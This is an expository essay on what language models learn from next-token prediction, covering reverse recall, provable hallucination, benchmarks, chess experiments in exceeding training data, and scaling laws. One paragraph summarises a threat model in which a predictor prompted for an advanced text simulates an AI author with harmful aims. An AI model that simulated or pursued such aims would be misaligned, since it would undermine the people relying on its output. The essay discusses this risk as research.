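Another remedy is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two versions of this on invented celebrities, and the models answered 86.4% and 45.0% of the reverse questions correctly. Both scores fell to 0% if training never hid the name. The internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those of different facts, so the models seem to have stored the two separately. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) similarly argues that transformers don't bind everything they learn about a thing into one concept.

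The gap was much smaller by 2026. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With written reasoning, the difference fell from about 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice questions, models did as well in reverse as forwards. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and only fail to recall it. That doesn't quite follow, because a model given four names can check each one in the direction it learned. This is the search from Bayes' rule with only four candidates.

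### Why an accurate predictor states falsehoods

A model may also say false things, even if everything it read was true. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The argument is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other information. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is nearly equivalent to the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it is about someone whose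 birthday the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

A base model that writes such statements as often as people do will write about unfamiliar people roughly 20% of the time. Since obituaries give dates and don't say "I don't know", the model has to name a date. It can do no better than spread its probability over the whole year, and a date sampled from that is wrong 364 times out of 365. (The facts that appeared once are only a way of estimating how many the text left out. The model may remember them perfectly well.)

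Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and *N* is the number of examples. If *s* is 20%, *m* is 364 and *N* is a billion, the error rate is at least 18.9% minus *δ*.

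The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the statements it gives a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold. Training keeps *δ* small because a systematically overconfident model could reduce its log loss by scaling its probabilities down. So the same training that makes a base model's probabilities accurate also leads it to state falsehoods when someone samples from it. More computation would not help, because the missing birthdays aren't in the text.

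*Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of Kalai and Vempala's original bound is uninformative once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala needed an additional assumption about the probabilities of those statements to remove this restriction. The theorem also doesn't show that every product must make things up. A program could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else, but it would predict human text poorly.

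Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers instead optimise for tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

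*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that works in much the same way with a threshold of one half, so that a wrong answer cancels out a right one. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In the first results from Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, the best models scored barely above zero. The best scores are now much higher on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. From the published figures, we can calculate how two of the leading models got there:

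| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the list, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about 69% of the time. That rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and only 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Models can evidently learn to withhold doubtful answers, as the theory allows.

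Short factual tests have their own faults. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced part of an older OpenAI test that contained wrong answers and drew on too narrow a range of sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only questions that models found difficult, so its scores don't show how often a model answers ordinary questions correctly.

### Tests across many subjects

Broad examinations test whether a model can both recall specialist knowledge and use it. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates answer 65% correctly, and skilled people from other fields answer 34% correctly, even with access to the web. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google were both reporting scores above 90% for their best models. This is good evidence of breadth, because the experts answered questions in their own subjects while a single model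 answered all of them. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions across 14 subjects. Like GPQA Diamond, it is multiple-choice, so a model can sometimes get the answer by ruling out the others.

Humanity's Last Exam, a response to scores like these, has 2,500 questions from specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The best models scored below 10% when it appeared in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 without tools and 53% with them.

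The starting score was low partly by design, because the organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. This rule also let in errors, because if a specialist submitted a wrong answer and the models gave the right one, the question counted as too hard for them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. Artificial Analysis now also runs HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can answer questions whose answers are already known.

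### Why so few discoveries?

In 2023, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that a treatment described in one paper might work for a disease described in another.

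People have made discoveries this way. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, have unusually thick blood. Almost nobody had connected the two. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support. Models are trained on far more papers than Swanson read. Sceptics argue that if models had combined what they learned from those papers, they should produce such connections all the time, so perhaps they have only stored many subjects separately.

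The evidence on recall helps explain this. To find Swanson's connection starting from the disease, a model has to go from "thick blood" to the substances known to thin it. Papers usually name the substance first and then give its effects, so the model has to recall the fact in reverse, and few documents mention it. A useful pair of findings is also unlikely to turn up by chance, since a million findings make about 500 billion pairs and nearly all of them are useless. Someone has to choose which pairs are worth considering, and usually has to run an experiment as well.

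Training on prediction also gives little direct reward for finding connections that nobody has written about, but it gives some for finding connections that people went on to make. A paper that reports a new link usually describes the separate findings first, so a model that can infer how they fit together will predict the rest of the paper better. Base models have succeeded at picking out the real results of neuroscience studies, which suggests that they learn some of this ability.

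In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he didn't know about. The executive had mistaken knowledge for discovery, but matching a problem to a forgotten paper is a task where wide knowledge helps.

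New proofs soon followed. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728, a question about factorials. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the result. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had no part in building either system, considered the solution more or less autonomous, though he warned that many of these problems had received little attention from experts. Lean can't check whether a proof is new, so mathematicians had to search the literature for earlier ones.

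The flaw that Claude models found in the SpoC encryption scheme is a second case from 2026. An automatic check again confirmed the result but not that it was new.

These results refute the claim that models never discover anything, but they don't show that prediction alone was enough, because all of these models had extensive later training. The proof and the attack also depended more on long reasoning within one field than on connecting distant fields. A more direct test, based on Swanson's discovery, would be to train a base model only on text from before 1986, give it the findings about fish oil and about Raynaud's syndrome, and see whether it assigns a higher probability to the treatment Swanson proposed than to others that would have seemed equally plausible.

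## Extrapolating beyond the training text

Swanson combined two published findings. A text predictor might go further and produce better text than any it has read. It could do this by canceling out individual writers' mistakes, continuing a text labeled as unusually high quality, or combining steps it has learned into longer solutions or new kinds of solutions.

### Cancelling individual mistakes

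Suppose that three chess players face a position with one good move and one bad one. Each picks the good move 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote gets it right if all three players do or if exactly two do:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is right 78.4% of the time, although no player is right more than 70% of the time. With 11 players the vote is right 92% of the time, and with 101 it is almost never wrong.

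A predictor trained on the games of many such players learns to give the good move a probability of 0.7. If a program samples from those probabilities, it plays like one of the players and is right 70% of the time. If it instead always takes the most likely move, it is in effect following the players' majority vote, and it is always right. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from how the program uses them.

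The good move doesn't need a majority, as long as no single bad move is more popular. If 40% of players choose it and the rest split evenly between two bad moves, lowering the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | Good move | Each bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They started with about a billion games from 2023 and trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the written moves. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. The models received no board positions, ratings or rules. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

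At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely move, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Neither exceeded its limit at ordinary temperatures. The model limited to 1500 didn't exceed its limit at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 points. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensible moves but lose through occasional blunders, because a vote removes the blunders and leaves the rest of their play mostly unchanged.

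This is good evidence that a predictor can beat everyone it learned from. The level the models reached is modest, however, since the average rating on Lichess is about 1525. People also lose games by running out of time, which the models can't do, so part of the rating difference may not come from better moves. But losses on time can't explain why the models improved at lower sampling temperatures.

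The Maia chess models show a similar effect, although their developers were trying to imitate people rather than beat them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine models, each trained on 12 million games between players in a narrow rating band. Each model predicted human moves best at or near its own level, with a peak accuracy of 51–53%. The model trained on players rated around 1100 was nevertheless rated 1487 in fast games on Lichess, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Maia plays the move it predicts is most likely. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) compares playing against this model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players.

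Language models benefit too. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved the answers of several models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on a reading test based on Wikipedia. More recent experiments favour whole answers that a model finds likely, rather than individual tokens. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of a complete answer *y*, they aim to sample *y* with a probability proportional to

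*p*(*y*)^α

where α is greater than 1. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) stresses that this is different from lowering the temperature at each step. Imagine a model that begins its answer with "Suppose" 60% of the time and then chooses equally among six different continuations. The other 40% of the time, it begins with "Since" and always continues in the same way. With α = 4, the single answer beginning with "Since" has a probability of about 98%. The corresponding token temperature, 1/4, leads to "Suppose" about 84% of the time, because the program commits itself to the first word before it can tell that the continuations disagree.

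*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that, when each model had one attempt, this method made base models about as good at reasoning problems as models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. Nobody trained the base models further or told them which answers were right. The method takes a lot of computation because the program has to rewrite parts of an answer many times and compare the versions. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that it changes the base model's choices mainly at a few points where the model is very unsure how to continue. This resembles the chess result, where a few positions accounted for most of the gain.

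These experiments show that ordinary samples understate what a base model can do. They don't show that the model reasons better than the people who wrote its training text, because the comparison is with another model.

### Mistakes that writers share

A vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters make. If 60% of players fall for the same tempting move and 30% find the right one, a program that samples normally is wrong at least 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes it wrong nearly every time.

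Chess players make some of the same mistakes. Anderson and colleagues describe a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, which the Maia models predict players will choose until they reach a rating of about 1500, so a committee of weaker players would vote for it. When someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time.

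Zhang and colleagues offer a related explanation for the failure of their 1500 model. In common positions, players in its training data chose less varied moves than players in the data capped at lower ratings. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 isn't a careless version of one rated 2000, because players at that level lack the same knowledge as each other. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, since they could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of a game.

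*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* makes the optimistic case with a competition at a fair in 1906. Visitors guessed the weight of an ox, and the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, only 9 pounds too high. The essay concludes that a language model is limited by the wisdom of the crowd rather than that of its individual members. But the crowd did well because some guesses were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled out. One commenter objected that errors in human reasoning might come mainly from bias, which averaging would do little to correct. When no expert has been able to answer a question, there is no particular reason to expect the most common answer to be right.

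A model can still do well where most people share a misconception, provided that the people who know better write more about the subject. Imagine that a lawyer and a cook write all the text on law and cooking. Each answers 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other, and writes 80% of the text in their own field. An answer sampled from a good predictor is then right

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

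of the time in both subjects, while each writer averages 60% across the two. The model beats both writers without any change of temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary sampling can't beat the best writer, but their proof assumes that all the writers are equally likely to write about everything.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested both effects in language models. They simulated experts on a set of invented facts, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by those experts. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors on the rest. After training on 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. In another, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy became nearly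 perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

The random errors in the 20% experiment are an ideal case, because they scatter over many wrong answers. On real questions, many people tend to give the same wrong answer. The experiment with specialists is more realistic, although plenty of people write at length about things they don't understand.

### Asking for text of a higher standard

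A text predictor's probabilities depend on who seems to be writing, so describing a better writer can improve the output. Astral Codex Ten retells a story about a user who asked an early GPT model a question and got a poor answer. When the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, the model gave a good answer. The model had evidently been able to give the good answer all along, although we can't tell from one anecdote how often such a request works.

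Chess ratings allow more precise requests. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate Maia models with a single model for all levels. Its input includes one of 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes. Changing the category can change the predicted move even when the position and the model's parameters stay the same.

A successor, Maia-3, puts ratings on a continuous scale. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the formula. The model has learned one list of 128 numbers that stands for weak play and another for strong play. For a requested rating *k*, it uses

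(1 − *k*/5000) × weak + (*k*/5000) × strong

A request for a rating of 1500 is therefore a mixture of 70% weak and 30% strong. The formula can just as easily be applied to a rating of 4000, which is far above any human player's. But the model can't learn from human games which moves should go with that rating, so it might play better than anyone it learned from, play the same as it does at its highest trained rating, or play badly.

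Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied such requests more closely. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on records of play by other programs. Each record repeats three items in sequence: the points still to be scored in the game, the current situation and the action taken. The model learns to predict each action from what comes before it. A user then states the score they want. The model picks an action, the program lowers the target by any points gained, and the cycle repeats.

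In one test, an agent has to pick up a key in one room, walk through an empty room and open a door in the next. The training data came from agents that moved at random and succeeded only 3.1% of the time. When prompted for success, the model succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on 1,000 of these attempts and 94.6% of the time after training on 10,000.

The model far outperformed the typical agent in its data, but the data contained some successes. A simpler model trained to imitate only the successful attempts did just as well, scoring 69.9% and 95.1%. Asking the model for success therefore worked as a way of choosing which examples to copy.

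Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out exactly how much such a choice can help. By Bayes' rule, imitating only the attempts that succeeded gives each action a new probability:

new probability = old probability × (action's success rate / overall success rate)

An action that succeeds more often than average becomes more common. Suppose that the people in the data choose between two actions equally often, so that they succeed half the time overall. The result of copying their successes depends on how much the choice matters:

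| Success rates of the two actions | Success after copying the successes | Success if one always chose the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% and 50.5% | 50.005% | 50.5% |
| 30% and 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 10% and 90% | 82% | 90% |

Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never makes the result worse. The method can make good choices more common. But an action that had zero probability before conditioning still has zero probability afterward, so the method cannot by itself introduce a choice that nobody made.

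### Requests beyond the data

A real model only approximates the probabilities in its data, so it may respond sensibly to a request that goes beyond that data. Chen and colleagues asked their model for scores higher than any in its training data. They report that this worked on some Atari video games, such as Seaquest, and conclude that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But its average score on Seaquest was only 2.5, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100, so it could improve a lot on its examples and still play far worse than the professional.

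Such a request may not work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain what a model does when the requested score is far above any in the data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) found that asking for higher scores generally helped within a reasonable range, but extreme requests could worsen performance.

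Asking a model for a high score can lead to bad decisions even when that score occurs in the data, because the score may have come from luck. Suppose that a safe investment always returns $60, while a gamble returns $100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Everyone in the data who made $100 took the gamble, so a model asked for $100 will always gamble and make $10 on average. Likewise, a model asked for the advice of people who became rich could give the advice of people who were lucky. Conditioning on a good outcome is safer where chance plays little part, as in chess.

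A model that copies successful attempts also struggles when no single attempt contains the whole solution. Suppose one traveller took a fast road from Leeds to York but then got lost on the way to Hull, while another wandered from Leeds to York but then took a fast road to Hull. Neither made a fast journey from Leeds to Hull, so the model has none to copy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem of stitching journeys together the central limitation of such models. To solve it, a model has to learn the roads and work out the route itself.

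### Combining learned steps

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a language model can combine what different writers know. They simulated experts who each knew one cluster of invented facts, and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on paragraphs by these experts. Each test question required two facts, and no single expert knew both, as if one expert knew who founded a company and another knew where that founder was born. The training text also included 80,000 statements that each combined two facts that one expert knew, so the model could learn what such combinations look like.

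| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing from which names and relations tend to occur together | 20% |
| Immediate answer | 34% |
| Immediate answer, after training on more varied wording | 37% |
| Written reasoning | over 60% |

The model could supply nearly all the individual facts, so most of its failures came from combining them. It still combined some facts when answering immediately, because those answers beat the guessing method and no expert could have supplied them. Results improved steadily with more training examples of combined facts. Written reasoning helped most because it turned one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, each of which some expert could answer. This way, a model can reach a conclusion that none of the writers of its training text could reach, using only steps that at least one of them could have taken.

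Each step in a long chain has to be very reliable. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 10 steps correctly about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

Researchers often test extrapolation by giving a model problems larger than any in its training. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to multiply numbers up to a certain size. It solved new problems of that size nearly perfectly, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. They concluded that such models often match pieces of a problem to similar pieces they have seen instead of learning a general procedure. Abreu and colleagues describe another study from that period, in which transformers that had seen the segments of a path couldn't work out the whole path.

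Small changes to a model's design can sometimes lead it to learn a general procedure. To add two long numbers, a model has to line up their digits, but an ordinary transformer struggles to track each digit's place. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish, Bansal and colleagues gave each digit an extra signal marking its place in the number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. The models extrapolated to problems five times as long, but the researchers had supplied part of the solution by marking each digit's place.

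Another remedy is to train a model on its own solutions to gradually harder problems, so that it no longer learns only from text that people wrote. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Cai and colleagues had a standard transformer solve problems a little larger than those it had trained on, and then trained it on those solutions. Repeating this took it from 10-digit to 100-digit addition. On harder tasks, filtering out wrong solutions was important because the model would otherwise learn from its own mistakes.

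Arithmetic is a narrow test, and it is hard to tell which problems are new to an ordinary language model. Talkie, the model trained on English from before 1931, largely avoids this difficulty. Levine and colleagues gave it examples of Python programs in its prompt and had it try to write others. Python first appeared in 1991, so unless later text leaked into the training data, talkie's only information about the language comes from the prompt. It has to combine those examples with what it learned about arithmetic, logic and following instructions from older books.

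In such a test, it matters how much a working program differs from the examples. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign may take some understanding of what the program does, but it is much closer to copying than writing a program with a new structure is. A simple count of working programs would give the two equal weight.

### A textbook from the future

These results bear on a more ambitious hope, that a very good predictor could be given the opening of a textbook from 2050, or a heading that announces a proof of an unsolved theorem, and write the rest. A comment under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests the heading "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively:". The commenter thought a future model might conceivably continue with a valid proof, even if the proof was beyond the people who wrote its training text.

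This idea comes partly from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer who uses the name janus, which argues that a model like GPT is best understood as a simulator. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the model has no fixed character and works out how a text would continue, whether the text involves George Washington or Darth Vader. Janus writes that a system able to predict everything is "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts". On this view, what the model can learn is limited by what all the texts together imply about the world, not by the abilities of the most capable person in them.

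*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examines how people might use such a predictor to help with difficult research, including AI safety research. They would describe circumstances in which the desired text would exist and have the model predict that text. More ambitious requests require describing less likely circumstances, and the paper argues that this adds risk. For example, the most likely author of a very advanced textbook might be an AI, and the model would then predict what that AI would write, even if the AI had harmful aims.

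One critic argued in 2025 that the approach fails for a simpler reason. On today's internet, a page that claims to be a textbook from 2050 is nearly always fiction, a discussion of how to prompt language models, or the work of a crank. A better predictor would assign these explanations a higher probability. Even if it could prove the theorem, the proof would be an unlikely continuation, so it would write something else. A weaker model might continue the page as if it were genuine, but further training would correct this error, which the critic compares to children saying "goed" before they learn "went".

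Bayes' rule shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that for every page with a valid proof under such a heading there are a million with an invalid one. The rest of the prompt then has to favour the valid proof by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits of evidence, to reach even odds. Claims of quality provide very little evidence, since cranks also say that experts have checked their work. A correct and original first half of the proof would provide a great deal, but someone would have to work it out first. As the critic says, a prompt that is informative enough might contain almost enough to derive the answer.

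Dates later than the training text cause a problem similar to that of a chess rating of 4000, because the model has no examples that show what the label should mean. A commenter under *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* suggested training a model on scientific papers up to 2010, each with its date and title, then giving it titles and dates from 2020. Another doubted that it would produce a real paper from 2020 rather than "a piece of fiction that could have been written in 2010". The model also couldn't work out everything in the 2020 papers. If one described a species of bacteria discovered after 2010, no amount of reasoning about earlier papers would reveal all the species' properties.

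I think the critic is right about the heading. Labels work in the chess models because higher ratings in the training data reliably go with better moves, whereas claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis go with bad proofs. Developers could change this by training a model on questions followed by good answers, but that is later training. The critic doubts this would be enough, because a model trained to imitate a well-informed person would say the problem is unsolved.

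A model could learn superhuman abilities from text that contains no superhuman behaviour, although the critic infers otherwise. The doctor's note from earlier is an example, since predicting it well takes more diagnostic skill than the doctor had. The critic argues convincingly that a sample from the wrong prompt won't show superhuman ability, but the model may still have it, and the critic accepts that models probably contain some discoveries that nobody has managed to extract.

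One way around the problem is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers instead of having it write one, as in the test where base models picked out the real results of neuroscience studies. This works only if someone can write down the possible answers first, so it suits choosing between hypotheses better than finding a proof.

How far better prediction leads towards truth depends on whether something outside the writer's opinion determined the next words. The critic also argues that prediction and truth eventually diverge, so that further progress in prediction only gives a better model of people's errors. This is clearly right for a widespread myth, since the best prediction is that writers will repeat it, but wrong for a biopsy result or a football score that people report accurately, because predicting the true answer then reduces the loss.

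Janus is right that the ability of the best writer doesn't limit what a model can learn, and the chess experiments confirm a modest version of this. The larger claim, that a model could recover everything its texts imply about the world, is much less certain. Many worlds could have produced the same text, and a scientist would choose between them by running an experiment. A model that only reads has to rely on the experiments that people chose to run and report.

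## Which of these abilities an imperfect predictor acquires

A perfect predictor would need most of the abilities described so far. A real model has a fixed number of parameters and a finite amount of training text, so it can't acquire all these abilities. As Kulveit argued, it will tend to use its limited computation where doing so reduces the loss most.

### What a limited model learns first

Suppose that an ability helps on a fraction *f* of tokens, saves *s* bits each time, and takes up *c* parameters. Its value per parameter is

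*f* × *s* / *c*

As a rough rule, a model should learn the abilities with the highest values first. The training text also has to contain enough examples of an ability, and partial progress toward it has to lower the loss at least a little. Otherwise, training has no direction in which to adjust the model.

For arbitrary facts, the rule depends only on frequency. At the earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, a fact that saves *s* bits takes *s*/2 parameters to store, so its value per parameter is 2*f*, where *f* is its frequency. This fits Li's finding that extra parameters helped most with moderately obscure facts, since small models already had the common ones and even the largest lacked the rarest.

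A general method can take up much less of a model's capacity than the facts it replaces. There are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, and a complete table of them would take more than 500 million parameters. A procedure for adding digits and carrying should take far fewer. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives "2534 + 7261 =" as an example of text where memorisation becomes very inefficient once the numbers are large enough.

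The table applies the rule to the abilities in the argument against the human ceiling. Most of the figures for savings per use come from earlier examples, but the frequencies are invented, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Ability | Example | Bits saved per use | Uses per million tokens | Bits saved per million tokens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author inference | Telling what kind of person is writing | 0.27 | 10,000 | 2,700 | Faint or ambiguous clues |
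| Breadth | Expertise in one field of 1,000 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 300 | Parameters needed to store facts |
| Speed | Giving a four-digit total without subtotals | 13.3 | 10 | 133 | Few sequential steps per token |
| Forecasting | Sorting football games by their likely result | 0.125 | 100 | 12.5 | Chance, and results that appear earlier in the text |
| Factoring | Finding a 512-bit prime from a product | about 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 | No known fast method, and almost no credit for partial progress |
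| Extrapolation | Writing better than anyone in the training text | 0 | 0 | 0 | No examples to predict |

Factoring saves by far the most per use but ranks near the bottom because the products it applies to are so rare. Breadth is worth more than its row shows, because the row covers only one field and the same saving is available in each of the other 999.

Extrapolation does not directly lower the loss, because the training text contains no examples of it. A model can acquire it only as a by-product of learning something that does. For example, a model that learns to carry digits because a table of sums would be too large can also add numbers that nobody has added in print.

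The training loss counts every token the same way, whether or not people care about it. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Anyone writing a test would ask for the country, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much toward the loss. A model can therefore lower its loss a lot without getting better at anything a test would measure.

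### Smooth averages and separate skills

Average loss falls very predictably as models get larger. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, if the model has enough data. Michaud and colleagues measured a similar exponent, −0.083, in Pythia, a family of open models trained on about 300 billion tokens. At Pythia's rate, a model with ten times as many parameters has a 17% lower loss, and halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters.

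Such a curve can't continue forever, because the loss can't fall below the entropy. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) therefore models the loss as a constant plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as its training text grows. The constant estimates the entropy of the text, and the paper's fit put it at about 2.4 bits per token. A later reanalysis of the same data gave about 2.6, so we don't know precisely how much excess loss remained.

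They also found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text, and recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter. Meta used about 37 for Llama 3.1 405B. These curves are harder to check for the leading models of 2026, because their developers seldom publish the number of parameters or the training loss. Developers also rely much more on later training, which the curves don't describe.

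A smooth average could hide many separate skills that a model learns one by one. Michaud and colleagues propose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model either has it or doesn't. If models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the *k*th most useful one helps on a share of tokens proportional to

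1 / *k*^(1 + α)

then a model that has learned the first *n* quanta has a remaining avoidable loss proportional to *n*^(−α). This is the same kind of curve that researchers observe. In the simplest version, every quantum takes the same number of parameters, so a model ten times as large learns ten times as many. With α = 0.083, its avoidable loss still falls by only 17%, because the additional quanta are needed so rarely. A small improvement in loss may therefore come with a great many new skills.

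The corresponding prediction for data is that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, so ten times as much text gives it about 8.4 times as many quanta.

To check that separate skills can produce a smooth loss curve, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles. Each input had 500 bits that identified the puzzle and 100 random bits. The network had to compute whether three of the random bits added up to an odd number, and each puzzle used a different three. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then fell quickly, but the average over all the puzzles fell smoothly. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency.

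Evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across seven Pythia models, with up to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. A simpler explanation, which they acknowledge, is that learning is gradual and there are no quanta. They had only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

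They then grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, putting two tokens together if training on them would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense. One consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, whereas the theory predicted −1.08. Given an uncertainty of at least 0.2, this is compatible with the theory but not a strong test of it.

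The model also treats skills as independent, though many depend on others. A predictor can't learn to infer a lawyer's specialism from her vocabulary before it has learned some legal vocabulary, however useful the inference would be.

### Sudden abilities and partial ones

Researchers have disputed whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow since 2022, when Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, one of their examples, models answered almost no problems correctly until they reached a certain size, and then improved quickly.

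Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right:

| Accuracy on each digit | Average loss per digit, if the model gives the true digit this probability (bits) | Whole answer correct |
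|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 3% |
| 70% | 0.51 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 59% |
| 98% | 0.03 | 90% |

A model that improves steadily on each digit will seem to learn addition suddenly if only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp jumps in arithmetic scores became gradual improvement.

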